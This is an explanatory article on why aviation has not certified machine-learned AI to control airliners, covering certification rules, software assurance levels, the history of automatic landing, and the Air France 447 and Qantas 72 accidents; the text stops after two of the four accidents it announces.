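# AI and the control seat: why aviation and other safety-critical fields hold it back, and what automation must prove

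## Background: autopilots, machine learning and how aircraft systems are approved

An autopilot is a system that holds or follows a flight path by rules its engineers wrote, within modes that a pilot selects. Working with other onboard computers, it flies most of an ordinary airline flight. Pilots usually take off by hand, engage the autopilot early in the climb and disengage it on the approach, though some aircraft can also land automatically. No airliner carries passengers under the control of artificial intelligence without a pilot. AI here means machine-learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written line by line. The usual explanation is that these systems are too unpredictable to certify. Certification is a regulator's finding, based on evidence, that an aircraft or system meets the safety rules. Whether that explanation holds depends on what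 regulators require of any system with authority over an aircraft, much of which they settled in the 1960s and 1970s.

### What the automation does and what the pilot decides

The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold a heading, an altitude or a track over the ground. A separate system, the autothrottle, adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed or a power setting. The flight management computer stores the route, a navigation database and the aircraft's performance data. It uses these to calculate the path and target speeds, which it passes to the autopilot and autothrottle.

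A routine descent shows how the pilot and the automation divide the work. An air traffic controller clears a flight to descend from 35,000 feet to 24,000. The pilot dials 24,000 into a panel and selects a descent mode. The autothrottle brings the engines back towards idle, the autopilot lowers the nose to keep the target speed, and near 24,000 feet a rule in the software switches the autopilot from descending to levelling off. If the pilot had dialled 14,000 by mistake, the autopilot would have flown to 14,000 just as precisely.

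The official definition of automation makes the same division. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) rules for large aeroplanes, defines automation as the autonomous execution of a task started by "a high-level control action of the flight crew". Pilots still decide what the task should be, including whether to fly around a storm, when to extend the flaps and landing gear, and whether to divert or abandon a landing. They also take back control when the automation disengages.

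EASA also requires cockpit equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way wherever its behaviour matters to the operation, and requires that the crew be able to intervene. This means a trained crew must be able to foresee what the equipment will do next, but they need not know how its software works.

### Written rules and trained models

An engineer can write a rule for when an autopilot should level off, but would struggle to write rules for identifying a runway in camera images taken in rain, at dusk and from every angle. For such a task, a developer can train a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. The developer collects images and labels the runway in each. The training procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error,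 until the errors are small enough. The developer chooses the data, the network's structure and when to stop training, but the training procedure sets the weights.

This makes failures harder to explain. If an autopilot levels off too early, its engineers can look for the rule responsible and the requirement behind it. When a neural network misses a runway, there is no such rule to find, only thousands of numerical weights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats this as the central difficulty. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says conventional methods assume that "a designer can explain every aspect of the system design", and that this assumption does not extend readily to AI.

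A neural network whose weights no longer change is normally deterministic, meaning it gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. The worry is that nobody may be able to predict its output for a picture unlike those in its training set.

The FAA therefore separates "learned AI", a model that its developer freezes before use, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service. A manufacturer can examine a learned model once, install it and monitor it. It may collect data from flights and train a better version, but the new version has to go through safety assurance again before it flies. With learning AI no one can check each version, because the versions arise in the air. Two aircraft that left the factory identical could be flying on different software a year later. The FAA regards this as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, perhaps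 with recurrent certification. (EASA's levels of AI sort applications by something else, the division of authority between people and machine.)

### From a list of failures to an approval

The main rule on system safety for large aeroplanes is numbered 25.1309 in both the US and Europe. The US version had stayed essentially the same since 1970, when aircraft systems were far less interconnected. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since September 2024, tightened it and brought it closer to the European text. The companion guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply, and manufacturers may propose others.

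The process begins with a system's functions rather than its technology. The manufacturer lists what each system is supposed to do and asks what would happen if the system stopped doing it or did it wrongly. Each answer is a failure condition, meaning the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it. Engineers grade each condition by severity, which determines how rare it must be. They then analyse the design, often with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Tests on the ground, in simulators or in flight support the analysis where needed. Finally, the regulator decides whether the evidence shows compliance.

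The grades and their limits are as follows.

| Failure condition | Effect on the aircraft and occupants | Effect on the flight crew | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
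| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too overloaded or distressed to be reliable | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

The FAA does not ask for a numerical demonstration for minor failure conditions. The rule requires catastrophic conditions to be "extremely improbable", which means that they are not expected to occur during the whole life of all aircraft of the type. For example, a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulate 75 million hours. If a condition has a one in a billion chance of occurring per flight hour, the expected number of occurrences across the fleet is 0.075, or roughly one chance in thirteen that it ever happens.

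The figures are averages over flight hours, but if a failure matters only during landing, the FAA does not let the manufacturer spread the risk over a ten-hour flight. The landing has to meet the limit by itself. In addition, no single failure must be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If experience shows that a supposedly negligible failure does happen, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable.

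That is why critical systems come with backups. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent failures. One is latent, which means that it can sit undetected, and the chance that it is present on a given flight is 1 in 1,000. The other strikes at a rate of one in a million per hour. The combined probability is

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,

which just meets the limit. The multiplication works only if the failures really are independent. A shared power supply or a leak above two adjacent computers could disable both at once. So engineers have to search for common causes, and the FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show their independence.

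### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA's account, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. It reasoned that system failures of all kinds together should cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours:

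10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

To check a new aircraft against that total, however, someone would have had to analyse every hazard on board and add up the results, which the British authority judged onerous and somewhat impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

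The FAA adopted the substance of the British guidance in 1982 and has kept the values since. EASA gives the same derivation and acknowledges that the hundred conditions were assumed "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would reach three times the original target.

The one-in-a-billion limit is therefore a convention, based on an old accident record and a round-number guess. The FAA defends it on the practical ground that fail-safe design, combined with these numbers and engineering judgement, has produced acceptable safety in service. The agency denies that the values are goals for accident rates. Someone who wants to put a neural network in control of an airliner could fairly question how the limit was derived. It would be harder to argue that the limit singles out neural networks, since it also applies to hydraulics, wiring and conventional autopilots.

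### The pilot in the calculation

This analysis treats people differently. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew errors. Specialists instead examine whether the crew will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. If the warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analysis may treat the response as successful. The FAA also says that crew action should not replace sound design. Although pilots have no assigned failure rate, they are the usual fallback, the person or system that takes over when automation fails or reaches its limits.

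The severity of an automation failure depends partly on whether a person or another system can take over. If an autopilot disconnects in calm cruising flight with a loud warning, and two pilots are there to fly the aircraft, the failure might well count as minor. With nobody on board who can fly and no other system to take over, the same disconnection would end in a crash. The permitted probability of that failure would then drop from one in a thousand per hour to one in a billion, even with identical equipment.

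An autopilot failure can be dangerous even with pilots aboard. The FAA notes that autoflight systems can have major, hazardous or even catastrophic failure conditions, although the rules may not require an aircraft to have such a system. For example, a sudden nose-down command just above the runway leaves the pilots no time to recover. In general, though, a system that assists a pilot has to meet an easier standard than one that replaces the pilot, whether engineers programmed its rules or trained a model.

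### Why software gets a level and no failure rate

Hydraulic pumps wear out, and their makers can record how often each kind fails and use that rate in a fault tree. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in a program is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, and an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause failures but is not itself a failure.

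To assign a probability to such an error, engineers would have to know which inputs trigger it and how often those inputs occur in flight. If they knew that, they would correct the error. Backup computers help less than backup pumps, because three computers running the same faulty program will all give the same wrong answer. Engineers can't test a complex system exhaustively, because it has too many possible states and they may not even be able to list them. The FAA applies its probability figures only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". For errors, it relies on development assurance, a planned and documented effort to find and remove mistakes before the aircraft enters service.

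The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011 together with its European counterpart, ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the DO-178 approach as one means of compliance but does not make it mandatory. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also allows alternatives if they ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

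DO-178C assigns software a design assurance level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A covers catastrophic conditions, B hazardous, C major and D minor. Level E covers software with no safety effect and has no objectives. The required work rises steeply with severity, from 26 objectives at level D to 71 at level A. For 30 of those 71, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

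Traceability is one of the main demands at level A. The developer must link every system requirement to more detailed software requirements, to the lines of code that implement them, and to the tests that check them. A reviewer must also be able to trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it, and the developer must justify or remove code that has none. At level A the developer must also account for any machine instructions that have no counterpart in the source code but were added by the compiler, the tool that translates the program for the processor.

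Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each element of a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program starts the landing flare, the final raising of the nose, if the aircraft is below 50 feet and two height sensors agree. Level B needs two tests, one that makes the whole decision true and one that makes it false. Level A needs three, with both elements true, only the first true, and only the second true. A decision with ten elements typically needs at least 11 tests at level A, which is heavy work but feasible. Testing every combination would take 1,024.

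Neither demand transfers well to a neural network. The FAA observes that nobody can trace thousands of weights to higher-level requirements, because no engineer derived the weights from those requirements. Coverage is easy to achieve but gives the developer little information, because processing a single image runs nearly all of a typical network's code, whether the answer is right or wrong. *What is DO-178C?*, published by AdaCore, which sells tools for this kind of software, describes supplements that adapt the standard's core guidance to three newer technologies. These include model-based development, in which tools generate code from a precise model of the system, but not machine learning.

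For a level A program, regulators accept a record of disciplined work as adequate for a function that must fail less than once in a billion hours. The record does not prove that the program meets that limit. Machine learning has no comparable record yet, which is a more precise objection than unpredictability.

### Evidence, reliance and acceptance

People who say AI is not yet trusted to fly may mean that the evidence for its safety is too weak, that pilots would not rely on it properly, or that passengers would not board. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

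The FAA uses the term "safety assurance" for the activities and documents that justify judging the risks acceptable. In its roadmap, it deliberately avoids referring to trust in AI, because trust suggests a relationship with something that can bear responsibility. In the FAA's view, an AI system can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, and the designer is responsible for the system's performance unless the law places that responsibility elsewhere.

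Pilots' reliance on a system should match what the system can do, which is called calibrated trust. Pilots rely too little on a system if they ignore a correct warning, and too much if they stop watching an autopilot near its limits. The FAA wants pilots to understand the modes and malfunctions of their automation, and it fears that describing AI with human names and language would lead them to expect human kinds of failure. More evidence about a system does not automatically improve reliance, because users of a system that almost never fails get little practice in noticing failures.

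The FAA cites a presidential order for the view that the adoption of AI "will depend significantly on public trust", but its roadmap leaves out the societal side of AI as beyond the agency's authority. Its standards nevertheless already include a judgement about what the public will tolerate. What the FAA calls the safety continuum is a range of risk levels that society accepts, strictest for scheduled passenger flights and least strict for experimental aircraft and small drones. If a system's failure could cause loss of control, its software may need to meet only level D on a small drone but would have to meet level A on an airliner, where the same failure could kill everyone on board.

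## Automatic landing: how autopilots gained authority, 1914 to today

Autopilots took over airline flying one task at a time, starting with tasks that a pilot could easily take back. On 31 December 1913 Orville Wright flew seven circuits of a field in Ohio with his hands above his head while pendulums worked the controls. On 18 June 1914 Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a stabiliser in France that soon displaced Wright's device. Sperry's stabiliser used gyroscopes (spinning wheels that keep their orientation while the aircraft moves around them) to detect and correct any departure from level flight. The evidence that each device worked was a public flight with its inventor within reach of the controls.

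Autopilots spread in the 1930s because flights were growing longer and constant steering exhausted pilots. In 1933 Wiley Post flew around the world alone, using an autopilot to share the work. Taylor (1945) wrote in *Automatic Blind Landing* that autopilots had so far served mainly to relieve pilots during long stretches of straight and level cruising. They flew less accurately at landing speeds, where the control surfaces have less effect and the autopilot must move them further to correct the same error.

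US Army engineers achieved a complete automatic landing on 23 August 1937, after two years of work and hundreds of test flights. *The First Automatic Airplane Landing*, in Vintage Aviation News, describes how a large Army aircraft landed itself near Wright Field, Ohio, in bumpy air and an adverse wind. The Army did not pursue the idea, according to *The First Autolanding*, an Air & Space profile of the system's designer, Carl Crane.

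Ten years later the US Army Air Forces automated an entire flight. On 21 September 1947 a four-engined C-54 transport took off from Newfoundland and landed in England 12 hours and 5 minutes later. *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (1948) reports that neither the pilot nor the navigator interfered with the equipment on the way. The controller followed a fixed sequence, according to a contemporary description reprinted in This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947*. It raised the landing gear at 50 feet and the flaps at 1,000, then held preset headings while counters measured the miles. After the last mile it homed on a radio station, lowered the gear and flaps, circled down to 2,000 feet and followed a radio beam to the runway. The pilot, Captain Thomas Wells, admitted that some touchdowns in the programme had been hard and was glad that the C-54 had sturdy landing gear.

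The crossing showed that automatic flight was possible, but one success was weak evidence of how often it would fail. A system that crashed on one flight in ten would still have had a 90 per cent chance of completing the crossing. TIME's *Science* reported an unusually fine day at the English airfield and 14 people on board. The newspaper Press, in *Aircraft Flies Atlantic Without a Pilot* (1947), described nine of them as an emergency crew.

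### Fog and the last 200 feet

Britain had a stronger reason to persist because, during the Second World War, bombers sometimes returned in the early morning to find all their bases covered in fog, and aircraft and crews were lost. In 1945 and 1946 the government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) to develop blind approach and landing for military and civil aircraft. For airlines, fog mostly meant cancelled and diverted flights. According to the newsreel *Fog Won't Stop Future Flying*, London Airport handled three and a half million people a year, and bad fog could still stop all of that traffic.

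The commercial case for automatic landing grew as aircraft became more expensive. *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969) reports an address by O. B. St John, then BLEU's superintendent, and gives Concorde as an example. Airliners carry reserve fuel in case they have to divert. On Concorde this reserve was likely to exceed 10 per cent of total weight, while the payload was about 6 per cent. If crews could count on landing at their destination, Concorde could carry less fuel and more passengers.

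Taylor wrote that radio guidance on the approach already let a skilful pilot descend to between 200 and 250 feet, some 1,200 yards short of touchdown, but the pilot then had to see the ground. BLEU considered showing the pilot a picture of the runway instead, but the radio techniques of the day could not supply enough detail.

American engineers preferred to keep the pilot in control. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) describes an FAA plan to place small beacons along the runway edges and draw the runway's outline on a cockpit screen. BLEU had studied the same idea and concluded that it would increase the pilot's workload and provide too little information. In 1961 the FAA sent a DC-7 airliner to BLEU's base at Bedford for three months of trials with the automatic system. The trials convinced the agency that full automation could work.

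### Following the beam and flaring

The Instrument Landing System (ILS), an international standard since 1948, guides an aircraft with two sets of radio signals. One shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centre line, and the other shows whether it is above or below the descent path. Each set consists of two overlapping patterns that carry different tones. The receiver compares the tones, which are equally strong on the correct path, and turns any difference in strength into an error signal for the autopilot.

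An autopilot that steered by this error alone would weave across the beam, because it would still be turning towards the centre line when it arrived there. It also needs a measure of how fast the aircraft is closing on the line. BLEU tried using the aircraft's heading, which was unreliable in crosswinds, and the rate of change of the beam signal, which was hard to extract smoothly. Taylor calculated a probable error of 16 yards from a hundred recorded approaches, meaning that half the approaches should fall within 16 yards of the centre line. The same spread at touchdown would put nearly three in ten landings off the side of a runway 50 yards wide.

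Part of the trouble was that nearby buildings reflected and distorted the beam. Charnley's *Blind Landing* describes a BLEU system that followed the ILS until the beam was no longer good enough, then used a magnetic cable for direction and a radio altimeter for height over the last stretch. Many airports had no room for cables a mile long, but by the early 1960s improved ILS antennas had made the cables unnecessary.

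The radio altimeter measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. BLEU used it to control the flare with a simple rule:

H + k × dH/dt = 0.

Here H is the height, dH/dt is its rate of change, and k is a constant in seconds. The rule makes the rate of descent proportional to the height, so the aircraft follows an exponential curve and descends more slowly as it gets lower. Taylor found that 4.5 seconds worked best for k. The aircraft then descends at 10 feet per second at a height of 45 feet and at 2 feet per second at 9 feet, and he considered the slower rate safe for touchdown. The curve itself would never reach the ground, so a designer has to aim it slightly below the runway.

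In the complete system Ferrier describes, the autopilot stopped following the ILS descent beam at about 200 feet and held its attitude and speed. At about 70 feet, the autothrottle began to reduce power and the autopilot began the flare. Just before touchdown, the autopilot removed the crosswind correction by lining up the nose with the runway. Engineers could predict what the autopilot would do at any height, but they still had to show that the equipment would almost never fail.

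### The target of one in ten million

By October 1958 BLEU had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings using only one of each piece of equipment, which the Royal Air Force (RAF) accepted. In March 1964 a minister told Parliament that some RAF bombers and transports already had fully automatic landing systems, but that airliners would need extensive trials to meet more "exacting" safety standards (Hansard, 1964).

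Those standards came from the Air Registration Board, which was responsible for civil airworthiness in Britain. According to Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10*, the board required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be less than one in ten million. The board, BLEU, manufacturers and airlines had worked on the question since the late 1950s. Howard (1992), in *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*, cites a paper on equipment reliability that he and a colleague submitted to one of the board's committees in March 1960. The board issued working requirements the following year. *The necessity for all weather operations* calls the target "a higher level than yet attained", so the automatic system had to be safer than existing practice.

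Setting a numerical target was new. Earlier rules mostly specified what designers had to build. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets. Automatic landing systems had too many connections and dependencies for that approach, so regulators set the required level of safety and left the manufacturer to prove it by analysis and testing. The Concorde programme then applied the method to other systems, which led to the limit of one in a billion per flight hour for a single failure condition. The landing target is measured per landing and covers the whole manoeuvre.

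Nobody could prove the target through test landings alone. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below one in ten million, an operator would need about 30 million landings without a fatal accident. BLEU's 2,000 landings, even if all had been perfect, could only rule out a risk above roughly one in 670. Manufacturers therefore had to calculate how often the equipment would fail and, separately, show how accurately it landed the aircraft when everything worked.

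The makers of the VC10, a long-range British airliner, did much of the second task by simulation and used flight tests to check the predictions. After more than 150 automatic touchdowns in the first phase, the third aircraft fitted with the system unexpectedly flared for too long and touched down well along the runway. The engineers had to reprogram the flare computer to tolerate small aerodynamic differences between aircraft of the same type.

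*Arming both ap for approach* (7478ti, 2016), a pseudonymous post on a pilots' forum, calls numerical risk targets a "fuzzy contrived" idea and says that American approvals relied on analysing hazards and failures instead. An anonymous recollection is weak evidence, but the doubt is reasonable because a calculated risk is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

### Why the Trident had three channels

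A channel is one complete set of the equipment that calculates and applies the autopilot's commands. With a single channel, a fault can steer the aircraft into the ground. With two, a monitor can compare their outputs and disconnect both when they disagree, but the comparison does not show which one is wrong. This design is fail-passive, meaning it disengages safely after one failure and leaves the landing to the pilot. The pilot can finish the landing in clear weather, but may not be able to see enough to steer in dense fog 30 feet above the runway.

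The Trident, a short-range jet that Hawker Siddeley built for British European Airways (BEA), therefore had three channels for its full automatic landing system. If one channel differed from the other two, the system excluded it and continued with those two. This made the design fail-operational, meaning it could complete the landing after one failure. If the remaining two channels then disagreed, the system, like a two-channel autopilot, could not tell which was wrong and had to disconnect.

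Suppose each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing, and the failures are independent. There are three possible pairs of channels, so the probability of losing at least two is approximately

3 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or 3 in 100 million. Even if every such loss were fatal, that would use less than a third of the permitted risk. A single channel would exceed the limit a thousandfold.

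The critical part of the landing is also short, which makes a failure during it less likely. If it lasts 36 seconds, a hundredth of an hour, a channel that fails on average once in 100 hours has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in that time. A single channel would have to average 100,000 hours between failures to meet the target by itself. All three channels must be working when the critical part begins, so checking them beforehand matters as much as the vote.

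Now suppose that one fault in something the channels share, such as a power supply, can disable all three, and that this happens in one landing in a million. The total becomes

10⁻⁶ + 3 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.03 × 10⁻⁶,

which is about ten times the permitted risk. Making each channel ten times more reliable would hardly change the result, because nearly all the risk now comes from the shared fault. Voting can even make matters worse. If two channels contain the same error, they outvote the one that is right.

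Designers could separate the power supplies and wiring, but all three channels still followed the same radio beam. An aircraft taking off ahead could disturb the beam, and all three would then follow the same wrong path. In 1969 BLEU was experimenting with inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's own motion, to make the system less sensitive to such interference.

The VC10 used a different fail-operational design. It had two autopilots, each with its own monitoring, and if the first failed during a landing, the second was supposed to take over. Lumsden writes that the second was often slightly out of step with the first, and the jolt of the changeover made it disconnect too. Both the Trident and the VC10 also suffered from nuisance disconnects, in which monitors switched off equipment that was working properly. Engineers eventually solved this problem on the Trident, but the VC10's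 disconnect rate never became acceptable for landings in the thickest fog, and British Airways removed the automatic landing facility in 1973. The airline also had less use for it on the VC10 because many of the aircraft's routes went to parts of Africa and Asia where fog was seldom a problem.

### From clear weather into fog

The Trident's authority grew in steps. The first was autoflare, in which the system controlled the aircraft's vertical path to touchdown while the pilot kept it lined up with the runway. Lord Chesham, speaking for the government in Hansard (1963), called this "a useful stepping-stone to full automatic landing". The Air Registration Board approved a two-channel version on 3 June 1965. A week later 80 passengers landed at Heathrow on the first scheduled flight to use it, according to *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a trade journal's news column. (Later accounts give other dates,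 including one in October.)

Approval for autoflare did not extend to fog. In November 1965 the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, said in a written answer in Hansard (1965) that airlines could not have a completely automatic system until more research was done. BEA used the Trident's equipment only within certain limits of visibility. In 1969 Tridents and VC10s were still making automatic landings on scheduled flights in good weather to build up experience. The pilots could see the runway throughout, so a failure did little harm and the airline learned from it. VC10 crews experienced erratic behaviour and disconnects, and Lumsden says their first reactions were not always positive.

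A French airline appears to have been the first to use automatic landing in dense fog. *Trident Autoland*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes an account of an Air Inter Caravelle landing in such fog on a commercial flight on 9 January 1969. The French authorities had approved the operation two months earlier, after tests that began in 1963. BEA's Tridents later made automatic landing routine on a larger scale, with more than 50,000 such landings in service by 1980. Even with no fatal accidents, that many landings could only have ruled out a fatal accident risk above about one in 17,000 per landing.

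The record also included problems that would not count against a target for fatal accidents. Ferrier attributes fatigue cracks in the wings of some early Tridents to hard automatic landings and says that BEA scrapped the affected aircraft.

### The categories and what they require

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, turned these steps into categories in 1965, working from the British requirements. Each category has two limits. The decision height is the height at which the pilot must abandon the approach unless the runway or its lights are in view. Runway visual range is how far along the runway a pilot on the centre line can see. The table gives the limits as Ferrier lists them, though authorities have adjusted the figures over time.

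| Category | Decision height | Minimum runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 550 metres |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 350 metres |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet | 200 metres |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet | 50 metres |
| IIIC | None | None |

A category is a permission that depends on the aircraft, the airport and the crew. If any of them qualifies only for category I, the flight must observe category I limits.

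The requirements for the aircraft's equipment depend largely on what happens after a failure. Brown and Gurney, of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, reported a general international view that landings in less than 400 metres' visibility required a fail-operational system, but also growing interest in simpler fail-passive autopilots. Regulators have since allowed fail-passive autopilots for some category III landings, with a decision height. If the autopilot disconnects above that height, the crew can climb away. Fail-operational equipment is still required where the crew may land without first seeing the runway.

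Approval also specifies the conditions of use, which would now be called an operational design domain. The VC10's system was approved for winds of up to 25 knots, tailwinds of up to 10 knots, and airfields no higher than 6,000 feet. The wind limit covered more than 98 per cent of the winds at Heathrow. In tests the aircraft had landed successfully in headwinds of 30 knots and crosswinds of 28 knots, so the limit for airline crews left a margin.

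Airports need accurate ILS signals and suitable lighting, and must keep aircraft and vehicles from disturbing the beam. A minister pointed out in Hansard (1965) that there was no point in landing in fog if the passengers could not then be moved, so airports would also need taxiway guidance and rescue services that could work in fog. By July 1969, BEA had spent £6 million on the Trident's equipment, according to Hansard (1969), but only Heathrow, Gatwick and Prestwick could support its automatic landings down to 600 metres, with one Heathrow runway able to go lower.

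Crews also need training. In *How does fog affect a landing?*, written for the British pilots' union BALPA, Landells says that landing in thick fog takes the autopilot, ground systems and techniques that pilots practise in regular low-visibility training. He adds that neither pilots nor airports relish automatic landings. Fewer aircraft can land each hour in fog, partly because they must fly farther apart to protect the radio beam that guides them.

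### How often airliners land themselves, and why crews still watch

There appears to be no reliable count of automatic landings. In *How often do airliners use autoland?*, an online discussion, an engineer who had worked on the systems of two airliners said he knew of no requirement for ground stations to log automatic landings. Airlines may keep their own records, but any worldwide percentage is a guess because no totals are published. Pilots generally land by hand when the weather allows it, as it does for most landings.

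Before an automatic landing, the pilots check that the wind and equipment are within limits. As in the rest of the flight, they also make the decisions, from which airport to use to whether to continue the landing. If a vehicle is on the runway, nothing in the ILS beam will make the autopilot climb. The pilots also watch for faults that the monitors miss and for the autopilot disconnecting, which in a fail-passive aircraft means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, for smaller aircraft, can choose an airport by itself, but it is meant for emergencies in which no pilot can fly.

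Close to the ground in dense fog, a pilot may have too little time and visibility to rescue a bad landing. Regulators let autopilots fly those few seconds without a dependable human fallback. They required redundant equipment as the backup instead, and allowed these landings only on runways, in weather and with crews that they had approved in advance.

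## Four airliner failures in which pilots were the fallback

Regulators generally accept the crew as the fallback, except in the last seconds of a fog landing, assuming that pilots will respond correctly and in time. Four failures between 2008 and 2025 tested that assumption. None of the systems involved used machine learning.

### Air France 447: four minutes and 23 seconds

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight second by second. (This BEA is France's accident investigation bureau, not the British airline that flew the Trident.)

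The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with the captain resting and two copilots at the controls. It measured its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. At 2:10:05 the speed readings stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected. The flight controls also switched from normal law, in which computers keep the aircraft from stalling, to a backup mode called alternate law, which lacks that protection. An aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

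The crew heard the disconnection alarm and the aircraft began to roll, but they had no indication of the cause. The flight control computers had detected a sudden drop in several measured speeds, but the cockpit screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. The BEA found that no message directed the pilots to the right procedure.

The copilot in the right-hand seat took over and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection, and neither pilot ever mentioned it. A different alarm had already sounded for 34 of those seconds.

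The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and all three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was stalling. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. The measured speeds soon became so low that the computers rejected them as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid again and the warning restarted. A confused crew could have thought that lowering the nose had caused the alarm.

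The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact, but much less time to save the aircraft. It left its safe range of flight within the first minute. The BEA judged that by about two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

The BEA found similar responses when it studied earlier A330 and A340 flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise. None of those crews applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and nearly all who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. The Air France copilots had practised a speed failure in a simulator some months before, but in a scenario they knew and without the stream of messages. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, when they were expecting them. The safety model nonetheless depended on pilots reacting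 to a stall warning within a few seconds, although most would hear one only a few times in a career.

Air France finished replacing the type of probe involved within two weeks, and EASA later banned it from A330s and A340s. The airline added simulator sessions on high-altitude flight in alternate law. The BEA made 41 recommendations, including training that involves surprise and a review of whether crews should get a dedicated warning when the computers detect such a fault.

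EASA's test pilots also reassessed the blockage of several probes in a simulator and confirmed its existing grade of "major", which permits a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. That grade is defensible only if the crew holds the aircraft steady and the speed readings return within a minute or so.

### Qantas 72: the aircraft ignored its pilot

On 7 October 2008, almost eight months before the Air France accident, another A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that the pilots had responded well and that the fault lay in the flight control software and a sensor unit.

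The software used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Three units each supplied a value, and the flight control computers normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead. This rule handled a single false reading, or spike, but not two spikes from the same unit 1.2 seconds apart, because the second could arrive as that period ended. The computers then accepted the false value and lowered the nose to correct a dangerous angle that did not exist.

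The first unit began sending false data at 4:40:26 Universal Time, and the autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The captain took manual control. His speed and altitude readings were fluctuating, and the crew heard both stall and overspeed warnings. Messages scrolled up the screen faster than the pilots could deal with them, and none suggested a problem with the flight controls.

Two minutes after the false data began, the computers pitched the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. By then nearly everyone who was not strapped in had hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

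The pilots could have prevented the dive by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit. They had no message or procedure directing them to do so, and the ATSB concluded that it was unreasonable to expect most crews to work it out in two minutes. Airbus issued a procedure after the accident. When the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew had the procedure and switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

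Airbus also rewrote the rule. The new version has no 1.2-second storage period and rejects an erratic sensor for the rest of the flight.

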